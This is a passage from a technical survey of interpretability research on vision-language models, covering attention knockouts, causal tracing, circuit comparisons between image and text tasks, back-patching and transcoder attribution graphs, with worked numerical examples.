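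The evidence for the text-mediated route is stronger than the evidence for two separate steps. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early drop was much smaller. In a LLaVA model built on Llama 3, the two drops merged into one, although the object patches still mattered later than the others. There may also be more patches without the object than with it, so blocking equal numbers of each would be a fairer comparison.

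In a test on LLaVA-v1.6-13B, removing all visual tokens from the last 20 layers left accuracy intact and cut inference time by about 40%. The model therefore doesn't need the visual tokens in those layers to produce these short answers. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) still presents the path from image to question to answer as the finding of earlier work.

### Describing a whole image

A description needs more information than a one-word answer. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs. They blocked either the generated words or the tokens of the request from attending to the image, then used GPT-4 to compare the objects in each new description with those in the original.

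Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original, with recall, the share of original objects that remain. For one photograph, the original description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, while the new one mentioned only a pigeon. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.5$$

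When the generated words couldn't attend to the image in any layer, the average score was 0.4. The practical maximum was about 0.8, because GPT-4 didn't always list or match objects consistently. The request contains nothing about the photograph, so its tokens must have gathered information from the image about the objects the model still named.

When the request tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score was zero, even though the generated words could still attend to it. In the published examples, the model repeated "I'm sorry" dozens of times or wrote that it had no access to visual content, rather than describing the image poorly. The request tokens must therefore attend to the image for the model to respond normally, but this doesn't prove that all the visual content has to pass through them, because the knockout may have pushed the model into a state that no ordinary image would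 produce.

Kaduri and colleagues also found that image access in layers 20 to 40 alone, about a quarter of the backbone, was enough for scores of 0.75 to 0.81. Small details seem to depend on the direct route from the image to the generated words. Some objects disappeared from the description when the generated words lost access to the image. In the middle layers, attention from the words for these objects in the original description peaked on or next to the object in almost 73% of cases.

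Follow-up questions also show that the request tokens hold only a partial summary of the image. The researchers kept the model's internal states from processing the request "describe the image", then asked yes-or-no questions about the same picture. With the request tokens alone, the model was 61% accurate, where chance is 50%. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention raised accuracy to 81%, compared with 85% for the full model.

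### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of patching that copies activations from a run with the clean image into a run with a corrupted one, to find which internal state can repair the answer. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the clean run's answer. If "brown" has a probability of 0.82 with the clean photograph, 0.02 with the corrupted one and 0.42 after restoring the token "dog" at layer 10, the score is 0.5. Half of the effect has returned through that one state.

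Palit, Pandey and colleagues adapted the method in 2023 to BLIP, an early vision-language model, corrupting the image with random noise. In 2024, Basu, Grayson and colleagues applied a version to LLaVA on questions that require both a photograph and a stored fact. They located the facts in the MLPs and attention blocks of early layers, whereas similar studies of text-only models had pointed to middle-layer MLPs. However, a high restoration score shows only that useful information passes through a part of the model, and the weights that store the fact could be elsewhere.

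Noise also removes everything in the image at once and gives the model an input unlike its training data. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues therefore replaced the noise in 2024 with a second real image that differs from the first in one aspect of its meaning. For the dog, the second image could show a similar black dog, so that restoring a state tests for information about colour rather than for a recognisable picture.

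### Newer models and backup routes

These studies all used models from 2024 or earlier. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 alongside LLaVA-1.5. They compared three tasks: recognising an object, giving its position in the image, and giving its position relative to another object. Each task used both simple coloured shapes and natural photographs.

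In their main test, they ran the model on one image and replaced the question tokens' activations in all layers with those from another image that had a different answer, so the visual tokens and question tokens supported different answers. They repeated the replacement with random noise as the input image, and also ran ordinary knockouts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with knockout results as percentage-point changes in accuracy.

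| Task | Answer followed the question tokens | Correct with a noise image | Final position can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Position, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |
| Relative position, shapes | 98.0% | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
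| Relative position, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |

For recognition, the answer almost always followed the visual tokens when they conflicted with the question tokens, so the final position normally uses the direct route. Yet blocking that route did not hurt performance, possibly because the question tokens can serve as a backup. In the noise test, they held enough information to recover most answers without a usable image. With this backup available, a knockout does not reveal the direct route's role.

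The noise column overstates how often the model would write the correct answer, because the scoring covered only words on a list of valid answers. For the positions of shapes, the model ranked "center" first in 399 of 400 runs, although the correct position always ranked highest among the four valid answers.

For relative positions, the text-mediated route dominated, as in the LLaVA results from 2024. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL showed a similar pattern. Recognition also shifted towards the text-mediated route when the prompt listed the possible answers. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little direct flow, because three of their six question types offered options. Neo and colleagues, by contrast, asked LLaVA to name objects and found that blocking the final position's access to the image reduced performance.

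When a knockout stopped question tokens from attending to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at recognising shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, while the newer InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL lost no accuracy. But Salazar and colleagues report that the replacement test showed direct recognition in LLaVA too. Putting information about the wrong shape in the question tokens therefore did little harm compared with removing all image information from them. LLaVA may need some general sign of an image in the question tokens before it uses the direct route. That would also fit the apologies that Kaduri and colleagues observed.

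The replacement test makes the visual and question tokens conflict, whereas in an ordinary run they agree. It therefore shows which has the stronger effect on the answer, but can miss a smaller contribution from the other. The researchers also analysed only image pairs that the model answered correctly, so their results don't cover cases in which a model encodes a detail and still answers wrongly.

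### When the model writes out its reasoning

A model's need for the image also changes during a long answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting questions about synthetic scenes and photographs. When the model answered immediately, it needed access to the image at the question tokens but not at the answer positions. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the image during the answer reduced accuracy.

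On the synthetic scenes, blocking that began after 32 generated tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss caused by blocking almost from the start. When it began after 64 tokens, the loss was small. Adding a text list of every object's colour removed the loss even when blocking began almost at the start, but adding a list without colours did not. Once the necessary details are in the text, the model can evidently use them in place of the image. If it has already written that the dog is brown, a later knockout may have no effect even though the answer originally came from the dog's patches.

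### Attention heads and attention weights

Backup routes also exist among individual heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, cut off one head at a time from the image. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score. They therefore disabled many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to estimate each head's contribution:

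$$\hat{\pi}(x) = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if head $i$ is intact and 0 if it is disabled, $\theta_i$ is its estimated contribution, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score, scaled so that 0 is the score with all heads disabled and 1 is the score with all heads intact. Disabling a head means replacing its image information with an average instead of zeros, which keeps its activations closer to normal. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in all ten models tested. This method identifies important heads but not how they work together, which is a question for research on circuits.

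When the task was to name the main object in a photograph, Kim and colleagues found that image information went to the final position and the tokens just before it, which mark the start of the model's turn. Little went to the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues left such formatting tokens unblocked, so these tokens may have provided part of the backup in their knockouts. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same problem for information about the question, which can still reach the answer through tokens in between after a knockout cuts the direct connection.

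A head's attention to the image was also a poor guide to its importance. In the LLaVA models, early heads gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little. A head's contribution depends on the size of the vector it moves as well as the attention weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.3. Even a large addition may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

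Attention weights are more useful for identifying important visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention weight correlated with its estimated contribution (0.70), although many tokens with high weights contributed little. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) tested this on the same model by stopping text tokens from attending to selected visual tokens. Blocking visual tokens that received high attention considerably reduced performance, while blocking those that received low attention had little effect.

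## Circuits for the same task in images and in text

Blocking attention can show that information about a dog's colour reaches the answer through the question tokens, but it doesn't identify the heads and neurons that process it there. To find them, researchers search for a circuit, a small set of connected components that can perform a task nearly as well as the whole model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that generative models use for the same task in images and in text, such as counting objects in a picture and words in a list. They wanted to know why models are usually more accurate with the text.

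### How to find and test a circuit

In this study, a component is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt, so the same head at the word "banana" and at the last token counts as two components.

As with the circuits in image encoders, the researchers test a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's score that it reproduces alone. Suppose a picture shows three bananas and the model answers "3". The researchers pair this picture with a counterfactual one whose answer is different, such as "5", and save the model's activations for the counterfactual. They then run the model on the first picture, but replace every activation outside the circuit with the saved one. They measure the logit difference (LD), which is the model's score for "3" minus its score for "5". If LD is 4 in an ordinary run, −4 when every component has its counterfactual activation,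 and 2.8 with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 6.8 of the 8 points between the two extremes, a faithfulness of 85%. The researchers average this over many pairs.

To avoid a separate run for every component, Nikankin and colleagues estimated each one's importance by attribution patching with integrated gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced for language models in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The method has five steps:

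1. Run the model on a prompt and on its counterfactual, and save each component's activation in both runs ($a_u$ and $a'_u$).
2. Blend the input vectors of the two prompts in five stages, from one fifth original to fully original.
3. For each blend, compute the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each component's activation. The gradient shows how fast the logit difference changes with the activation, and one backward pass gives it for all components.
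4. Average the five gradients, multiply by the change in activation and drop the sign:

$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

5. Average these scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring components.

Ordinary attribution patching uses a single gradient, which can miss an important component. Suppose an activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the logit difference rises with the activation up to 2 and then stays flat. Patching the component would lower the logit difference by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so its score would be 0. If the activation changes evenly across the five blends, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates from a single gradient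 explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. Hanna and colleagues found that on six tasks in GPT-2 small, averaging gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as those from a single gradient, and often more faithful.

Nikankin and colleagues use the scores only to choose components. Their faithfulness test then replaces real activations, so a poor estimate is more likely to make the circuit too large than to let a bad circuit pass. But the test has a weakness, because they leave all the connections among the selected components intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, keeping all outgoing connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

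### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin and colleagues wrote prompts for five tasks, each with an image version and a text version:

- **Counting:** how many objects of one kind appear among seven objects.
- **Arithmetic:** the result of a calculation, either typed or shown as a picture.
- **Colour ordering:** the colour of, say, the third of four objects from the left.
- **Factual recall:** an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, given the name or a photograph. The researchers removed photographs with obvious hints, such as a basketball player holding a ball.
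- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each cell gives the accuracy with text first, then with images, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour ordering | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
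| Factual recall | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Sentiment | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

Accuracy was higher for text in 13 of the 15 cases. For each model, task and form, the researchers took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness above 80%. They report that these circuits contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, although the sizes listed in their appendix average about 5% and 13%. Image circuits are larger partly because an image fills more positions. Eight of the 30 circuits contain 20% of the components, and none contains between 10% and 20%. Three of those eight have a faithfulness of 92 to 95%, so smaller circuits would probably also have exceeded 80%.

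### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers divided each circuit by position. The data positions hold the image or the text about the objects, the question positions hold the question, and the answer position is the last token of the prompt. They then measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they also measured the overlap $o_{\text{rand}}$ of random circuits of the same sizes, and rescaled the result:

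$$o_{\text{norm}} = \frac{o - o_{\text{rand}}}{1 - o_{\text{rand}}}$$

If two circuits of 100 components share 30, the overlap is 30/170, or 0.18. With a random overlap of 0.05, the normalised value is 0.13.

On average, the text and image circuits shared about 18% of their components. The normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question positions and 38% at the answer position. The 12% overlap is the most surprising, because the question is almost the same in both forms.

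However, an overlap of 12% may not be low for circuits made largely of neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to find circuits in language models, and the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 16%. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for a single example. Nikankin and colleagues' scale runs from the overlap of random circuits to perfect overlap, but a more realistic maximum would be the overlap between two text circuits found from different sets of prompts.

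Differences in size also lower the overlap. If an image circuit contains every component of a text circuit plus three times as many others, the overlap is 25%. The image circuit was larger in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

### The swap test

Two circuits with different components can still perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the image and text circuits. They put the question part of the image circuit into the text circuit, did the reverse, and measured the average faithfulness of the two hybrids. They did the same for the data and answer parts. For comparison, they swapped in the same number of random components.

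Swapping the question parts or the answer parts left faithfulness high, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of random components. The image and text circuits therefore differ mainly in how they process the image or the list of words, before the question and answer positions use that information.

Redundancy can explain why parts with so few shared components are interchangeable. Suppose three heads at the question tokens, A, B and C, all write "count the bananas" to the residual stream, and later layers need this signal from any two of them. Small differences in the heads' scores might lead the search to select A and B for text, but B and C for images. The circuits would then share only head B, even though either pair would work for both text and images.

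Bayat Makou and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a simpler setting. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each worked well on the other kind of input. Even repeated searches with the same kind of input gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Finding different components in an image circuit and a text circuit is therefore not enough to show that the model uses two different procedures.

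The swap is less exact at the data positions because no word corresponds to a particular patch. The researchers matched heads and neurons by layer and index, and kept each swapped component active at every data position. The drop in faithfulness shows that the text components can't replace the image components, but not what the image components compute instead.

### Back-patching a picture of bananas

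Nikankin and colleagues next compared each visual token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer. The highest cosine similarity for each visual token, averaged over the image, rose with depth. By the layers where this similarity was high, other positions had already received much of their information from the image. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports something similar for pictures of black dots, where before about layer 15 the count depended mainly on the image positions.

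This suggested that visual tokens become useful too late. To test the idea, the researchers used back-patching. Suppose Qwen2-VL sees three bananas among seven objects and wrongly answers "2". With the setting that worked best for counting, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and save the visual tokens' activations at layers 19, 20 and 21.
2. Run it again on the same input, and replace the visual tokens' activations at layers 14, 15 and 16 with the saved ones.
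3. Let the run continue and read the new answer.

In the second run, the question tokens can attend to visual tokens that have had five more layers of processing. No weights change, and the model receives no new information about the picture. If the answer becomes "3", the model could already produce the representation it needed, but only in layers too late to use it.

Back-patching raised Qwen2-VL's counting accuracy by about 4 percentage points, closing half of the gap between images and text. Over all models and tasks, the average gain was 4.6 points, or about 32% of the gap. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for sentiment in Pixtral. Without the Pixtral sentiment gain, the average would be about 3.7. Accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

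These gains come from the best choice of layers in each case, found by searching many combinations. The counting task for Qwen2-VL had 383 image questions, so a gain of 4 points is about 16 more correct answers. The best of several hundred settings could have gotten some of those right by luck. Choosing the layers on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another would remove this advantage.

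### Is it the timing or the extra computation?

Back-patching also gives the visual tokens more processing, which might help even if it doesn't make them more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, whose tokens are already text. The gain was smaller than from back-patching images in about 79% of cases. But in factual recall, the control did better for more than half of the layer choices in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3.

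The control is weaker than the 79% suggests, because accuracy with text was often close to its maximum. Qwen2-VL answered 99.2% of the arithmetic questions correctly in text form, so extra computation could have added at most 0.8 points, compared with 32.4 points for images. It would be fairer to compare how often back-patching corrects a wrong answer in each form.

Repeating the procedure gives better evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers copied the activations back up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. They suggest that repeated patching produces activations increasingly unlike those the model normally processes. Extra layers therefore don't help indefinitely, but the result doesn't show whether the first round helps because the visual tokens resemble text or because they are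 better processed in some other way.

A small study of PaliGemma seems to suggest the opposite. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied visual tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and found that the output barely changed. They conclude that visual representations undergo little transformation. If so, back-patching would have little to improve. But the last layers may no longer use the visual tokens, as Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA when they removed them. Replacing the tokens at that stage would then have little effect even if they had changed a lot. Copying the early tokens into the middle layers changed the output more.

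### Recognising a landmark too late to recall its country

Back-patching originally addressed a problem with text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied two-step questions, such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of the transistor?" Earlier layers tend to identify the inventor, and later layers are then used to find the mother. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second.

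Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, apply this account to images. To name the country of a glacier in a photograph, a model must first recognise the glacier and then recall where it is. They compared 14 models with their own language backbones, which received the name in place of the photograph. They first asked each model to identify what the image showed and dropped the images it got wrong, so the comparison is about recalling facts. Accuracy was lower with images in 11 of the 14 models. These are some of the results on 1,000 questions, including a version that asked for reasoning before the answer:

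| | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Attribution patching showed that the important locations in the text-only backbones were the early layers at the words of the name and the middle to late layers at the last token. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL used both locations for images too. The three LLaVA models tested used only the later one for images, so they seem to bypass the early MLPs that normally help recall facts about a name.

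To test this, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong but its backbone got right. They saved the backbone's early MLP outputs when it was given the name, then inserted them into LLaVA when it was given the image. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching LLaVA's own visual tokens corrected 13%.

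The 35% result shows that LLaVA's later layers can use what the early MLPs normally provide. But the inserted outputs came from a run that contained the name and possibly the fact itself. The researchers also chose the position using gradients that favoured the backbone's answer, which was correct in these tests. The low score for back-patching is evidence against the simplest version of the timing account, under which moving the model's own late visual tokens to earlier layers should have helped more.

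Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes to identify the object in an image from the activations of the question tokens. Accuracy was poor until the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models, but high throughout in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The probes measure when information about the object reaches the question tokens, so the late rise in LLaVA is compatible with evidence that the visual tokens themselves are readable much earlier.

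Reasoning could help by putting the name into the text, where every layer can process it as words. As this explanation predicts, reasoning helped LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral much more when they were given images than when they were given names. But the same was true of Gemma 3, which had no gap to close, so reasoning must also help with images in some other way.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* and *Too Late to Recall* both attribute the problem to the timing of visual processing, but they disagree about Gemma-3-12B. Nikankin and colleagues found a 14-point gap in factual recall, while Venhoff and colleagues found none. The two studies used different questions, and only Venhoff and colleagues excluded images that the model failed to recognise. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from failed recognition, which would also help explain why back-patching improved factual recall so little.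 Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need better processing at the question positions to identify what the image shows.

### Single-word answers and fixed templates

Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits by position, so they used only prompts with a fixed layout. In the text version of factual recall, for example, the first tokens always contained the name, and the researchers filtered out names of the wrong length. They also cut scene descriptions to 20 tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a way to group tokens into spans of varying length, but the spans must still appear in the same order in every prompt.

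A circuit found with one layout may not apply to another. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement using several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, although the model, task and modality were the same. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

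The image and text versions of the task also differ in wording and layout. For example, the text prompt "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play?" has an opening sentence that the image prompt lacks. Some of the low overlap between the circuits may therefore come from the template, and comparing two text templates for the same task would show how much. This is less of a concern for the swap results, because the question and answer parts of the circuits worked in both versions despite these differences.

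Testing only short answers limits the findings more. When an answer had several tokens, the researchers scored only the first. For 10 × 48, the circuit therefore accounts for the "4" in "480" but might not produce the other digits. Describing a picture differs even more from these tests, because the model can attend to the image again between words. The back-patching gains on VQAv2 suggest that the timing problem extends beyond the five templates, but the researchers did not look for circuits for those questions.

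## Circuits built from transcoder features

A circuit of heads and neurons shows where a model performs a task, but because many neurons are polysemantic, it reveals little about the concepts involved. Researchers can instead build circuits from sparse features found with transcoders. Each circuit is a graph of how features led to the model's output on one prompt. This method doesn't need the fixed templates that Nikankin and colleagues relied on, but a graph for one photograph may not apply to another.

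### A layer's computation instead of its state

An SAE breaks down a state. It shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder breaks down a computation, because it receives an MLP's input $x$ and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

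Each feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to in the input, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Suppose an MLP writes "Mars" when its input contains both "red" and "round", by computing max(0, red + round − 1). An SAE trained on the MLP's output might have a feature for Mars. A transcoder feature could have the same output direction, but its encoder weights would also show that it requires both "red" and "round".

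Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because SAE features are difficult to connect across an MLP. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on the rest of the input. The connection between two transcoder features at the same position is simpler because its strength, leaving aside normalisation and attention, is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

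### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version of the method that researchers later adapted to images. It has six steps:

1. Replace every MLP with a transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and position, record the error $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ and add it to the replacement model as a constant.
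3. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from this run. An attention head then only moves vectors in fixed proportions, which makes it linear.
4. Create a node for each input token, each active feature at each position, each error and each likely next word.
5. Compute the strength of the edge from every node to every later one.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

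For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \big(f_s^{\text{dec}}\big)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, f_t^{\text{enc}}$$

Here $f_s^{\text{dec}}$ is the source's decoder direction and $f_t^{\text{enc}}$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J$ describes how a vector travels from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another MLP. A target's incoming edges add up to its total input, apart from constant offsets.

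Steps 2 and 3 give the replacement model exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, but they don't ensure that it would react the same way to a change. Without these corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts.

### A three-node example

Suppose a model receives a photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet", and a circuit has three nodes. The first is feature R, which responds to a reddish disc at one visual token and has an activation of 4. The second is feature M, which represents Mars at the last word. The third is the output "Mars". One attention head gives the visual token a weight of 0.5 and copies its vector to the last word's position. The example ignores normalisation and offsets.

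| Edge | Source direction | Target direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| R to M | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3 |
| M to "Mars" | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| R to "Mars" | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 |

M's activation is 3, and the score for "Mars" is 6 + 2 = 8. If M had an activation of 4 in the original model, the missing 1 would have to come from another node, such as an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where their contributions come from.

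To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the sizes of the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example, "Mars" gets 0.75 from M and 0.25 from R, and M gets 1 from R. R's total influence on the output is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, although its direct edge is the weakest in the graph. The method keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. In language models, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

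### Transcoders for Gemma 3

Yang, Xiong and colleagues applied this method to a generative vision-language model in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 MLPs in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, of which 48 could be active at a time. They used 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers as training data. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

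In every layer, transcoders trained on this mixture left a smaller share of the variance unexplained than transcoders trained on text alone, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features make the model's activations easier to explain. But they measured each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, and mixing text and images can lower the unexplained share without improving reconstruction. For example, if an MLP's outputs have a variance of 1 on text and 1 on images, and the transcoder's average squared error is 0.2 on both, then 20% of the variance is unexplained on text alone. If the average outputs for text and images are 4 apart, an even mixture has a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, and the same error leaves only 4% unexplained.

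A fairer test would measure both transcoders on the same visual tokens. It would also show how much researchers lose by using text-trained collections such as Gemma Scope 2 on images.

### Labelling features on visual tokens

Researchers label a text feature by reading the words that activate it most. A visual token isn't readable in the same way, so Yang and colleagues used Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder to estimate which parts of the image each visual token draws on. They used a method called attention rollout:

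1. In each of the encoder's last $K$ layers, choose the heads with the most concentrated attention and average their attention weights.
2. Add 1 to the weight that each position gives itself, to account for the residual stream, and rescale the weights to sum to one. If a patch gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and 0.6 to another patch, the new weights are 0.7 and 0.3.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices $\tilde{A}$ across the layers:

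$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L-K+1)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-K+2)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(L)}$$

Each row of $R$ becomes a heat map for one visual token. A person then looks at the images and heat maps for the tokens that most activate a feature and decides what the feature represents.

The heat maps are the weakest part of the method, and Yang and colleagues report that they sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region. Rollout uses only attention weights and leaves out the vectors that the heads move. In LLaVA's backbone, Kim and colleagues found that a head's attention to the image was a poor guide to its contribution. Each map also belongs to a token, so features for "red", "round" and "Mars" that were active at the same token would get the same map. A person could tell them apart only by comparing their top images.

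The encoder's heat maps also can't show what happens later in the backbone, where Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions. By layer 20, a token may contain information from a distant part of the image that its heat map doesn't highlight.

When the general image collection didn't make a feature's meaning clear, the researchers added 20 to 100 pictures related to the image they were tracing. Adding thirty pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to label. But the added pictures can make a label too narrow. If a feature responds to wet brown fur and many of the new pictures show sea otters, it will look like a sea otter feature.

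### From Mars to Earth

In the graph for a photograph of Mars, a general "planet" feature leads to more specific visual features. These lead to a feature for both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars", and this feature contributes most to the output. The graph for a sea otter includes features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names and for the Pacific coast where sea otters live.

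Yang and colleagues found that features combined visual and word meaning only from about layer 20 of 34. Most earlier features belonged to either images or text, although some features for numbers in low layers may combine the two. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that visual tokens match text features only in the later layers of Gemma 2. It is also compatible with the evidence that images and words align from the first layer of Gemma 3, because a transcoder keeps only its strongest features and may represent an image and a word with separate features even if their directions are similar. Yang and colleagues labelled only features that appeared in their graphs, so they don't know how common joint features are in each layer.

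The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, which weren't in the image. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association, but the features may instead be mislabelled. A feature with space shuttles in its top images might respond to any bright object against a black sky, including Mars.

The arithmetic example is also open to interpretation. When the model was given a picture of "1 + 2", visual features for "3" became active in the middle layers. In the main text, the researchers suggest that the model does part of the calculation visually, but in the appendix they propose that word-like features for mathematical operations do it. They acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish a feature that helps with a calculation from one that represents its result. They also found features for groups of three objects, but none for six when the model miscounted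 a six-fingered hand.

To test the Mars graph, they made a second graph for a photograph of Earth with the same prompt, "This is the planet". They then ran the model on the Mars image again while suppressing the Mars features in the middle layers and activating the Earth features from the second graph.

The features in later layers and the output both became Earth-related. The researchers hadn't set these later features directly, so the result supports the links in the graph better than a changed answer alone would. But the test used only one pair of photographs, and the researchers judged the effects of their interventions qualitatively. Activating unrelated features at the same strength would show how much of the change was specific to Earth.

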